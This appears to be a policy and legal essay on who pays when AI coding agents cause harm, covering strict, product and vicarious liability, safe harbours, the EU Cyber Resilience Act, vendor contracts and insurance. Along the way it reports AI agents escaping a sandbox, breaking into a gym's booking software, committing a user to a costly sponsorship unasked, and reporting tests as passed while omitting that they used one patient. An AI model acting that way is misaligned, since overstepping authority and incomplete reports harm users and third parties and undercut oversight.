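Senator Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Durbin introduced a comparable bill, the AI LEAD Act, in the United States in September 2025. It would class all AI systems as products and let the Justice Department, state attorneys general and individuals sue their developers, according to Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *Durbin, Hawley Join to Introduce Products Liability Cause of Action Bill*. Claims could rest on defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express promise, or strict liability. The bill would also count financial injury as harm, which would remove one of the main obstacles in data theft cases.

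Deployers would be liable mainly for modifying a system without permission or misusing it. Even then, Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains, they could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer is available and solvent. This protects a small business that bought a dangerous tool in good faith. The rule suits coding agents less well, because a deployer can do a lot of damage without modifying anything, for example by giving an agent the password to a live database and not checking what it does. Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* summarises the bill's findings, which cite teenagers who died after using chatbots. A teenager has far less control over a chatbot than a company has over its coding agent.

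Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that President Trump's December 2025 order against burdensome state AI laws doesn't address product liability, so its effect on state product claims is unclear. Roll Call reported that Hawley announced another bill in September 2026, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He still calls agents "a product", but recklessness is much harder to prove than a defect. A vendor that never thought to build in an ownership test would probably not be liable under this bill.

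### The booking company as the manufacturer

In the dental theft, the booking service is a product as well as the coding agent. Under the Directive, the booking company is the service's manufacturer, even though an agent wrote the code. A service that shows patients' records to strangers is almost certainly defective, and neither the company's care nor the thief's crime would be a defence. But the thief only copied the records, so most patients would recover nothing under the Directive. A patient with a diagnosed psychological injury could claim. The others would do better to claim under the General Data Protection Regulation, which allows compensation for distress.

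The agent is the vendor's product, and the patients could sue over it too. They would face the same limits on recoverable loss, and would also have to show that the agent was unsafe. One missing check probably isn't enough, because the public isn't entitled to expect perfect code from the agent. The patients could have enough if they also showed that the agent omitted the check far more often than its rivals did, or that the vendor had promised secure code to people who couldn't test it.

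In the United States, the patients would probably lose a product claim against either company. A court might well accept that the agent and the booking service are products, since each supplier sells the same software to all its customers. The bigger obstacles would be the thief's crime and the fact that most of the losses were financial. Courts have been more receptive to claims that faulty software physically injured someone, and Musser cites a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart. If a coding agent had written the monitor's software, the patient would have a strong product claim against the monitor's manufacturer and a plausible one against the agent's vendor.

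For stolen records, negligence remains the better claim in the United States. Besides *Flores*, the patients could cite a ruling in litigation over a large data breach at the hotel company Marriott. According to IAPP, a federal judge found that Marriott's technology supplier, Accenture, had its own duty of care to the hotel's guests.

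## The view that the company behind the agent should pay even if it was careful

A coding agent can cause a loss even when everyone behind it took reasonable care. Negligence law and most American product liability law leave that loss with the victim. Axios describes the choice between that result and strict liability as a core dispute about AI agents.

The main economic argument for strict liability is that it makes companies consider how much risky activity to undertake, as well as how carefully to do it. In the earlier figures for the booking company, an outside test cut the yearly chance of a theft to 1%, which left an expected loss of $24,000 a year. Suppose the company buys the test and the page then earns it $15,000 a year. Under negligence, the company keeps the $15,000 and the patients bear the $24,000 expected loss. Under strict liability, the company would lose an average of $9,000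 a year on the page, so it would raise its price or drop the page.

Courts could hold even a careful company liable by classifying the use of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. Alternatively, they could treat the agent like an employee, so that the company pays for harm caused by the agent's carelessness, as an employer would.

### From reservoirs to AI models

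Strict liability for dangerous activities goes back to the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). Rylands had a reservoir built for his cotton mill, and the water broke through old mineshafts beneath it and flooded Fletcher's mine. Rylands hadn't known that the shafts connected to the mine, but he still had to pay. Under this rule, someone who keeps something on their land that is "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for the damage if it does.

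In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, which invites comparison with *Rylands*. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) accepts that an escaped agent fits the old wording, but argues that English judges are unlikely to create a new strict liability for it. Judges now treat *Rylands* as a branch of nuisance law that covers isolated escapes from land, and they require that the type of harm was foreseeable, though not the way it came about. According to the blog, negligence and trespass to goods will probably cover most of the reported incidents.

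It also points out that the first victim may get nothing under a negligence rule, because a company that had no reasonable way to know about the hole in its sandbox may not have been careless. After that incident, the company and its competitors know more and have less excuse. Strict liability would compensate the first victim too.

American courts developed *Rylands* into a broader doctrine. The judge, rather than the jury, decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, and the Restatement (Second) lists six factors to weigh. The table applies these factors to ordinary coding work and to agents that are very good at breaking into systems.

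| Factor | Routine coding | Running an agent with strong hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk | Low for most tasks | Higher, and hard to estimate |
| Great harm is likely if something goes wrong | Usually lost data or money | Possibly damage to hospitals or power supplies |
| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | Partly true, but simple tests help a lot | Plausible for the newest models |
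| The activity is uncommon | No | Yes, while few organisations do it |
| The place is unsuitable | Rarely relevant | Perhaps, if the agent can reach the open internet |
| The danger outweighs the value | No | Disputed, since the same skill helps defenders find flaws |

Routine coding clearly does not qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity. The Restatement (Third) makes this even clearer, because it requires only that the activity carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it be uncommon. Driving kills many people but is too common to qualify, and having an agent write web pages is also common.

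The case for including powerful agents is better. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) starts from AI developers' own statements that their models are rapidly getting better at breaking into systems, partly because of specific training, and that guardrails are bound to be imperfect. If so, he argues, advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that no amount of care removes. He suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. Juries would no longer have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what was reasonable.

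Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, and that applying it to stolen data and financial loss would stretch it. His main example is also a problem for his argument, because he describes the July break-in as the result of testing an advanced model with few safeguards, which sounds like ordinary carelessness. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because careful maintenance and inspection could have prevented the leak. An AI company could make the same argument by pointing to the safeguards it failed to use, but it would then be admitting negligence.

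Another difficulty is deciding who carries on the dangerous activity. Courts apply the doctrine to whoever sets off the dynamite, and rarely to the manufacturer. A vendor that runs an agent on its own servers resembles the blaster, while a developer that publishes a model's weights looks more like the manufacturer. Strict liability applied this way would give developers a reason to give up control of their models.

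The doctrine would help victims when a crime links the company's activity to the harm, since the criminal's involvement is a serious obstacle in American product cases. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives storage site near Anchorage to hide what they had stolen. Alaska's Supreme Court still held the companies storing the explosives strictly liable, because such a crime was not extraordinary. Someone who steals a powerful agent, or tricks it into attacking a hospital, is in much the same position as those thieves.

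Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink into killing their young, and Washington's Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because the risk of such a reaction is not what makes blasting dangerous. By the same logic, a model's hacking ability could justify strict liability when the model breaks into a system, but not when it leaves an ownership check out of its code.

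### Weil's extra damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) calls for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. He made the underlying argument at length in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, so that developers pay for harm that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

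Ordinary strict liability does little to deter a company from risking a disaster that would bankrupt it. Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse, even if the company was neither malicious nor reckless. The award would reflect the damages from a possible disaster that no court could collect.

Ramakrishnan's example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible $200 billion disaster shows how this could work. Suppose the same weakness causes 10,000 small incidents for every disaster, and each costs a victim $1 million. A court could never collect the $195 billion that exceeds the developer's assets. If that amount were spread over the small incidents, the developer would pay $19.5 million for each, on top of the victim's $1 million. The totals below are the sum of the programme's price, the payments for small incidents and the developer's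 own expected loss in a disaster.

| Safety programme | Price ($m) | Expected small incidents | Total under ordinary strict liability ($m) | Total with Weil's extra damages ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 300 | 4,200 |
| Basic | 10 | 100 | 160 | 2,110 |
| Advanced | 50 | 50 | 125 | 1,100 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 10 | 215 | 410 |

The developer buys the advanced programme under ordinary strict liability, but with the extra damages it buys the comprehensive one, which is best for society. This is a good reply to the insolvency objection, at least in theory.

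The award depends on how many small incidents occur for each disaster, which nobody knows. If the number were a million instead of 10,000, the extra damages should be $195,000 per incident. At 10,000, the company would also save about $20 million for every incident it hid.

The law is another obstacle. Most states allow punitive damages only for recklessness or worse. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards more than nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and Weil's award here is 19.5 times. A legislature can change the recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limit. It could still require developers to insure against large disasters, which Weil also supports, and leave insurers to estimate the risk.

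Weil's extra damages make sense for an agent that breaks into other people's systems, since the next break-in might be catastrophic. They make little sense for a missing check on a booking page, which isn't a sign that anything much worse was about to happen.

### The CLAIM Act

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. It would hold developers accountable for harm that their AI agents cause, according to her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. That matters to people like the gym owner and the dental patients, who have no contract with the developer. They could seek damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems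 Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

A clearer right to sue would make a careful developer pay only if claimants no longer had to prove fault. If they still had to prove it, the Act would be closer to Ramakrishnan's proposals, which keep the negligence standard and make it easier for victims to use.

The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy is narrower in that it concerns hacking, but broader in that it covers the operators of agents as well as their developers and adds criminal liability (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Trahan released her text as a discussion draft, which invites comments before a formal bill. With the current Congress about to end, any such bill will almost certainly have to wait for the next one.

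### Treating the agent like an employee

Vicarious liability makes even a careful employer pay, but only when an employee has done wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* stresses this requirement. Before a company can be liable for its AI agent on the same basis, the law needs a way to decide when the agent's conduct counts as careless.

The institute would give AI agents legal duties of their own, without necessarily making them legal persons. It worries that a court that pretends an agent is human will overlook how differently agents and humans behave. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) would give the agent no duties and would treat its safety features as evidence of the care taken by the people who built, adapted and used it. This fits current law more easily, but liability would again depend on human fault, so a careful company would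 pay nothing.

It is also unclear who the employer would be. The booking company chose the task and could stop the work at any time, while the vendor determined how the agent does it. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says it remains unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell models to do (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Courts have dealt with a similar problem when one company lends a worker to another. They usually ask who had the right to control the work that went wrong, and some make both companies pay. Under that test, the deployer would usually be responsible for the choice of task and access, and the vendor for the agent's general behavior.

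### Careless compared with whom?

The most familiar benchmark is a reasonably competent human engineer. Experts can explain to a jury what such an engineer would have done, and a company can't lower the standard by replacing staff with software. But this benchmark is too low for an agent that can do things no human can, such as reading an entire codebase before changing one line.

Courts could instead compare the agent with other AI systems that do the same work. An expert could give the same request to several rival agents and count how many make the mistake. This has the same weakness as relying on industry custom. If every agent on the market omits ownership checks, none of them falls below the standard.

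In *Reasonable AI*, law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes a mixed standard that draws on both humans and AI systems. One simple way to apply such a standard is to weight each group by its share of the work.

The choice of benchmark can decide a case. Suppose an agent writes the gift-card code for an online shop, and the code accepts the same card twice if a customer sends two payment requests at the same moment. Competent engineers often miss this kind of flaw because it never shows up when one person tests the page. Suppose also that the agent leaves the flaw in 100 of every 1,000 such tasks.

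| Benchmark | Flaws per 1,000 tasks | Was the agent careless, at 100? |
|---|---|---|
| Competent human engineers | 600 | No |
| Comparable agents | 20 | Yes |
| Mixed, with agents doing half the work | 310 | No |
| Mixed, with agents doing 90% of the work | 78 | Yes |

The agent is excellent compared with people, and the shop would have been worse off hiring an engineer, but the agent makes the mistake five times as often as its rivals. The comparison with rivals seems fairer here, because the shop could have bought one of them. Under the mixed standard, the agent counts as careless once agents do more than about 86% of the work, even if it hasn't changed.

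Comparing average rates also departs from how courts treat people. A courier who runs a red light is negligent even after twenty years without an accident. If courts judged agents only by their averages, an agent that was safer than most engineers would never count as careless, even when it made a mistake that any engineer would have avoided. Courts would do better to judge difficult tasks by averages and simple ones by whether a competent engineer or a comparable agent would have made the same mistake.

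### Judging the agent's built-in checks

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) avoids these comparisons by judging how the developer designed the agent. Under Yao's Reasonable Agent Standard, the agent must describe any high-risk action and get a person's confirmation before taking it. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect outsiders or commit the user to large payments. The agent must also disclose its sources and uncertainty when it gives advice that people may rely on, and check during long tasks that it is still doing what the user asked. The company that controls the logs must keep reliable ones, and a court could hold missing logs against it.

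Yao points out that coding agents' existing permission prompts track technical risk and may miss legal risk. In early 2026, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A system that checks only technical permissions treats sending an email as harmless, even if the email commits someone to a large payment.

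For agents that stray from their task, Yao borrows from employment law. An employer still pays if a courier makes a short detour for coffee and hits someone on the way, but usually not if the courier takes the van on a private trip to another city, which lawyers call a frolic. In Yao's view, an agent is on a frolic if it replaces the user's goal with a different one. The user is then no longer responsible, and the developer is liable under strict product liability for building an agent that could drift without checking back.

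Which category applies depends on the steps recorded in the log. In the Davos case, a chain of steps connects the request to the sponsorship, so the agent pursued an authorised goal by unauthorised means. The agent that broke into the Australian gym's booking software did the same. Yao compares such cases to hiring an independent contractor, where the client sets the goal but generally isn't liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. The developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent take such steps without confirmation, and the user may share the blame if the user knowingly gave it broad authority.

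These analogies are imperfect. A victim can still sue an employee who causes harm while acting outside their job, or a contractor who does something wrong, but nobody can sue an agent, so Yao has to find someone else to pay. Even in product liability law, American courts judge most design defects by reasonableness. The contractor rule could also reward vague instructions, since a deployer who tells an agent to "sort out the database" controls its methods less than one who lists every step.

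The confirmation requirement depends on people reading what they confirm, and most of Anthropic's testers evidently didn't. Yao would accept a user's decision to switch off confirmations only if it was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk. A similar test should apply to each approval, because a vendor that shows an engineer sixty nearly identical prompts an hour has not obtained meaningful consent to the last one.

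### What strict rules might cost

Strict liability could discourage useful software. Suppose the booking page also saves patients and dentists $20,000 a year in phone calls. With the company's $15,000 profit, the benefits total $35,000, which exceeds the $24,000 in expected losses, so the page is worth having. But if the company had to pay for every theft, it would lose $9,000 a year and drop the page, unless it could charge for some of the time saved. It probably could, since dental practices pay for the service and know what their receptionists cost. Ramakrishnan's objection is stronger for free tools.

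Strict liability could also suppress experiments and entrench large companies, because a big vendor can absorb a $2.4 million claim that would ruin a start-up. Dickinson fears that new technology laws will have these effects. But vicarious liability and the rule on abnormally dangerous activities are old, general rules made by judges, so his argument is stronger against a special AI liability act than against a court that extends these rules case by case.

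Small deployers may also be unable to pay. The booking company probably couldn't find $2.4 million, and making it strictly liable wouldn't change that. Mukherjee and Chang describe a Roman law compromise for a similar problem. A master whose slave traded on his orders owed the full debt. If the slave was only managing a fund the master had entrusted to him, creditors could generally claim no more than the fund was worth. A modern legislature could similarly cap a careful deployer's liability at a fixed sum and keep full liability for a careless one. The cap would make the careful deployer's costs more predictable, but victims of a large theft would go partly unpaid.

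Rising benchmarks worry vendors for a different reason. If courts compare agents with the best available, an agent that was good enough in March may fall below the standard by December. Courts can reduce this problem by comparing an agent only with others on sale at the time for a similar price, and by giving deployers a reasonable period to upgrade. Doctors already face standards that rise as medicine improves. Comparing agents with human engineers wouldn't avoid the problem for long, because competent engineers increasingly use AI to check their own work.

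### Would the dental patients win?

The patients would lose a claim based on abnormally dangerous activity, whether they sued the booking company or the vendor. Writing a web page with an agent is common, simple tests greatly reduce the risk, and most of the losses are financial. *Rylands* wouldn't help them in England, since nothing dangerous escaped from anyone's land. The CLAIM Act could help against the developer only if the final text treated a theft through a flaw in the agent's code as harm that the agent caused.

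Vicarious liability is more promising, although American courts don't yet treat agents as employees and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has rejected the idea for England. If the agent were judged by the standard of a human engineer, the patients would only have to show that a competent engineer would have included the ownership check, and that is easy to show. The booking company would then be liable even if its own engineer had done nothing wrong. The patients would still need a state that recognises a duty to protect their data, because an employer pays only when the employee's conduct would itself be a wrong against the victim.

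Vicarious liability adds little on the original facts, because the company was itself careless in skipping a ten-minute test. It would matter more if the agent had included the check for ordinary appointments but not for cancelled ones, and the page had therefore passed when the engineer tested it with two accounts. A jury might excuse the engineer for not testing cancelled appointments, yet find that a competent programmer would have protected both kinds. The company would then win under negligence but lose under vicarious liability.

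If the agent were judged against other agents, the result would depend on a test that either side could run. The omission would look careless if 99 of 100 comparable agents included the check when given the same request, but the patients would probably lose if half of them left it out. A mixed standard would favour the patients as long as people still did much of this work, because people would usually remember the check.

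Under Yao's standard, the vendor could argue that the agent took no high-risk step without confirmation, since the engineer approved the page before it went live. The vendor's defense is weaker on disclosure, because the agent reported that its tests had passed without mentioning that they had used only one patient, which was the fact the engineer most needed to know.

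## The view that written security rules, contracts and insurance should decide

Under the approaches so far, the booking company would learn what it should have done when a jury reached its verdict, perhaps years after the theft. Other companies would learn little from that verdict, because juries don't give reasons and the next jury may disagree. Some critics of this system want legislators or expert bodies to write down the required precautions in advance. The companies involved would then divide the remaining risk through contracts and insurance.

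### A minimum standard with a safe harbour

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2019 to plan the American response to cyber threats, proposed a rule that is easy to apply. As Musser describes it, a software company would have 90 days to release a patch after learning of a vulnerability, and victims could sue only if it missed the deadline. The dental patients would lose under this rule because nobody at the booking company knew about the flaw before the theft.

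The Biden administration's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy called for a law making companies liable for insecure software, with a safe harbour for those that follow recognised security practices. The cybersecurity lawyer James Dempsey worked out a version in a 2024 paper, which Musser summarises. A company would be automatically liable for certain very bad practices, such as selling software with a password that customers can't change. If it had followed specified secure coding practices, the safe harbour would protect it from claims over other flaws. Courts would apply product liability to the remaining cases. Dempsey thinks companies need the safe harbour because the ordinary test for a design defect would expose them to unpredictable and unlimited liability.

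It would be hard to put the missing ownership check on a list of very bad practices. A scanner can find a fixed password, but it usually can't tell which records a page should keep private, because public pages, such as a shop's product pages, also fetch records by number. A workable rule would have to require an action from companies, such as testing every page of private records with two accounts.

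Congress has not passed a law of this kind, and federal policy has moved the other way. In June 2025 President Trump revoked much of a Biden order on the security of federal contractors' software. According to Musser, the White House said the order had put "compliance checklists over genuine security investments". In January 2026 the White House budget office dropped the government-wide requirement that software suppliers formally declare that they follow secure practices, and left each agency to decide whether to require this.

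Several states have safe harbours for companies that suffer data breaches. Ohio's 2018 law gives a company a defence if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. The programme can suit the company's size, and when a framework changes, the company has a year to comply. Utah and Iowa have similar laws. Connecticut's protects only against punitive damages, as does a 2025 Texas law for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Since 2024, Tennessee has blocked class actions over security incidents unless the company was at least grossly negligent, and it doesn't require the company to follow a framework.

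An Ohio-style law could protect the booking company even though nobody ran the ten-minute test. The patients would answer that a security programme that let an untested page go live didn't conform to any serious framework, so a court would still have to decide what was reasonable. Some scholars would avoid that dispute by having an independent body certify companies in advance.

The effect of a safe harbour depends on what a company must do to qualify. In the earlier figures, an $8,000 outside test cut the yearly chance of a $2.4 million theft from 4% to 1%. Suppose a written programme costs $10,000 and by itself cuts the chance only to 3%. Suppose also that a jury always finds the company careless if it skipped the test and, because of hindsight, finds it careless half the time even if it ran the test. The last three columns show the company's yearly cost, including the damages it can expect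 to pay.

| Company's choice | Patients' expected losses | No safe harbour | Safe harbour for a written programme | Safe harbour for a programme that includes the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $96,000 | $96,000 | $96,000 | $96,000 |
| Test only | $24,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Programme only | $72,000 | $82,000 | $10,000 | $82,000 |
| Both | $24,000 | $30,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |

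Without a safe harbour, the company buys the test. If a written programme alone qualifies for the safe harbour, the company drops the test and the patients' expected losses triple. If the safe harbour also requires the test, the company adopts the programme, buys the test and still saves $2,000, but the patients lose the damages they would sometimes have won.

### What the rules say about agent-written code

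The obvious basis for a federal safe harbour is the Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. It tells organisations to review and test their code and to fix vulnerabilities, but mostly lets them decide how much to do based on their own risks. The 2022 version predates coding agents, and a 2024 supplement deals mainly with building AI models. In January 2026, NIST was still asking the public how to secure AI agents. Musser notes that Choi considers NIST's documents too flexible to serve as legal standards. Choi's criticism is reasonable, because a company could claim to follow the framework whether it tested a great deal or hardly at all.

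Agreement on a minimum is possible, though. Musser cites a review of 47 Federal Trade Commission cases, which found that the agency's settlements required a consistent but adaptable set of basic security practices.

OWASP has more specific rules for coding agents. The agents should work in an isolated environment with temporary passwords and no access to live systems. A person should review every changed file, and a named person should be responsible for the security of each change. OWASP also tells teams to write the tests for logins and access rights by hand, and to include attempts that should fail. The booking company broke this last rule, and following it would probably have exposed the flaw.

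Other rules on the list are harder to justify as legal duties. For example, a person would have to review a change to a button's colour as well as a change to the code that protects patients' records. Many agent changes in public projects have no recorded review, so a safe harbour that required companies to follow the whole list would protect few of them. OWASP wrote the list as advice, so it did not need to weigh each precaution's cost against the loss it prevents.

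A company can also follow written advice without becoming much safer. The Open Source Security Foundation publishes sample instructions that engineers can give to an AI coding assistant. One is to add "role-based access checks where appropriate". The dental page could have had such a check and still let the thief in, because the thief and the victim both had the role of patient. Another is to run or simulate security scanners and keep correcting the code until it "passes all simulated scans". A simulated scan is only the model's prediction of what the scanner would find, so a safe harbour should require the output of a real scanner.

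OpenSSF (2025) bases its guide on expert opinion and published recommendations. It expects to revise the guide and doesn't present it as a settled standard. For example, it advises against telling the assistant to act as a security expert, because this made the results worse in some experiments, but it may change that advice as evidence accumulates.

Rules for a technology this new can go out of date before a legislature passes them. In 2025, a rule requiring a person to approve every command an agent runs would have seemed sensible. Many of Anthropic's testers later approved a dangerous command, so a company that replaced human approval with a better automated check would have made its systems safer while breaking that rule.

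### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, goes much further than any American rule. It covers software and devices that connect to other devices or to a network, and puts most of the duties on the manufacturer. A company is the manufacturer if it develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A business that sells an app is its manufacturer even if a coding agent wrote every line. The agent's vendor is the manufacturer of the agent if it supplies the agent as a program to install.

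A manufacturer must assess the product's security risks, choose secure default settings and protect data from unauthorised access. It may not release a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. After release, it must keep testing the product, fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. If it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. Breaches of the main security duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

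Under the Act as adopted, the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and most of the others apply from 11 December 2027. The Act doesn't apply in England. British rules for connected consumer devices are much narrower, but they include a precise ban on universal default passwords.

The Act generally excludes services that people use only through a web browser. If a company also offers a phone app, the Act covers the app and the server functions it depends on. The same missing ownership check, leading to the theft of the same records, would therefore fall under the Act if patients could also see their appointments in an app, but not if they could see them only on a website.

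The Act also leaves a lot to judgement. Manufacturers must use "appropriate" access controls, and most of them can assess their own products. This wording will stay useful longer than a detailed checklist, but someone still has to decide how much testing was appropriate for a page that shows patients' records. The Act does not itself give victims a claim for damages, though a breach can help them show that a product was defective under the EU Product Liability Directive.

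### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the developers' tools to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing how the model should behave and where it tends to fail, and keep those documents up to date. The protection would not cover fraud or recklessness.

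Ohio's law rewards a company for taking security measures, while the RISE Act would reward the developer mainly for disclosure. Disclosure has some value, but a developer could publish how often its agent leaves out ownership checks and do nothing to make this less frequent.

The bill would rarely apply to coding agents, because it covers only licensed professionals and no state licenses programmers. If Choi's campaign for a software profession led states to license programmers, the bill would leave engineers liable for errors that their tools' developers no longer had to pay for. Congress has not passed the bill, and like the AI LEAD Act it will lapse in early January 2027.

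### What the vendors' contracts promise

Supporters of leaving the matter to contracts argue that businesses can decide better than a court who should bear a risk, and can adjust the price to match. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, bind the business that signs up. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, they limit Anthropic's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits and lost data. If the booking company pays $100 a month, it could recover at most $1,200, the loss on 20 of the 40,000 stolen records. If an agent deleted the company's own database, the exclusion for lost data could leave it with nothing.

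Vendors also avoid promising that the code will be secure. Musser finds that software companies' contracts routinely refuse to guarantee security and are routinely enforced by American courts, even when the customer had no chance to negotiate. English courts have more power to intervene. If English law governs the contract, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 generally lets a court reject an unreasonable liability cap in a company's standard terms.

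An indemnity is a promise to pay if someone else sues the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include one for intellectual property claims over output from its API, through which other companies' software uses its models. If an agent copied a competitor's code, OpenAI might pay for the resulting lawsuit, but the indemnity wouldn't cover a claim over a missing ownership check. Another OpenAI agreement gives the customer ownership of the output, but that doesn't determine who must pay a third party harmed by it.

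The intellectual property indemnity could be a model for a security indemnity. In the wording ConductAtlas quotes, it doesn't apply if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" certain safeguards. A vendor could promise to pay for thefts that exploit flaws in its agent's code, provided the customer keeps the built-in security tests on. In the earlier invented example, halving the number of missing ownership checks on 500,000 pages a year saved $5 million, so covering all the thefts would cost the vendor $10 million, or about $20 a page. Many businesses would pay that for a page of patients' records. But they might then stop running their own tests, which would let more flaws through and raise the price.

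Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over what agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The company also said it was unclear when an agent's action legally binds the business that deployed it. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports that the company expects that customers and users may bring claims.

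The public version of the filing, from October 2026, lists negligence, product liability, consumer protection and failure to warn as possible grounds for claims. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, adds that the company regards the question of product or service as open, and that the answer could affect how much it has to pay. The filing undercuts the claim that contracts have already settled the matter. It is not a prediction that the caps will fail, because companies describe their risks broadly in these documents to avoid being sued by investors over what they leave out.

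### Musser's argument for protecting customers

Musser thinks most proposals for written rules confuse two problems. A safe harbour makes liability more predictable, but it doesn't limit how much a company owes if it falls outside it. The Solarium Commission tried to limit this amount to 15% of a company's annual revenue, apparently for each lawsuit. SolarWinds, a software company hacked in 2020, had 425 of the 500 largest American companies as customers. If each of them had sued and won the maximum, SolarWinds would have owed almost 64 times its annual revenue.

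Many proposals also limit liability to vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. Musser compares two incidents that each caused about $10 billion in losses. In the 2017 NotPetya attack, state-backed hackers slipped malicious code into a Ukrainian company's accounting software, and the company could hardly have stopped them. In 2024 CrowdStrike released its faulty update, apparently without proper testing. Under most proposals, only the Ukrainian company could be liable, because no hacker was involved in the CrowdStrike failure. For coding agents, such a rule would cover the dental theft but not a case where an agent wipes a customer's database.

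The rule could also lead to worse software. A company nearing the Solarium Commission's 90-day deadline would have a strong reason to rush out a patch, even if the patch broke its customers' systems, because it would be liable for the vulnerability but not for the damage from the patch.

Musser sees the lack of liability as a failure of contracts and proposes an alternative that would mostly let only customers sue. Customers can't judge how carefully a company wrote its software, usually can't see the code, and can't negotiate the terms. Patients and lawyers' clients are in a similar position, so the law lets them sue for malpractice whatever their contract says, and courts are suspicious of attempts to disclaim that liability. Musser wants the same protection for software customers. Volunteers who give their code away would not face these claims because they have no customers.

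This reasoning applies less well to coding agents than to most software, because the customer can read and test the code the agent writes. The booking company's engineer could have found the flaw in ten minutes, so the company has a weak case for overriding its contract with the vendor. A florist who can't read code has a much stronger case. So do the dental practices that bought the booking service, because they couldn't see how it protected their patients' records.

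Musser accepts that many victims would go without a remedy, but argues that lawsuits by businesses would still make software companies careful, because a business with a data breach usually loses far more than any one of its customers. That may be true, but the patients wouldn't receive any of the money.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance can help victims who have no contract with the company that harmed them, because it gives that company the money to pay. Insurers can also demand precautions before they sell a policy. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyber policy after a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the manufacturer had wrongly claimed to protect its servers with a second login step, and the two companies agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could ask a company whether someone other than the agent tests access to private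 records. If the company said yes without running the tests, it could lose its cover and might then be unable to pay its victims.

Some insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for several other kinds of policy, including professional liability. The Verisk exclusions matter less for the dental theft, since general liability policies seldom pay for stolen data, but an exclusion in the booking company's cyber or professional policy could ruin the company.

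Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2025, Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London have offered policies for losses from AI tools that perform badly. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company audits agents against its own security standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. These companies have a financial reason to keep their requirements up to date, which a legislature lacks. But they have little claims history, and a company that both writes the standard and sells the insurance may be tempted to pass too many customers.

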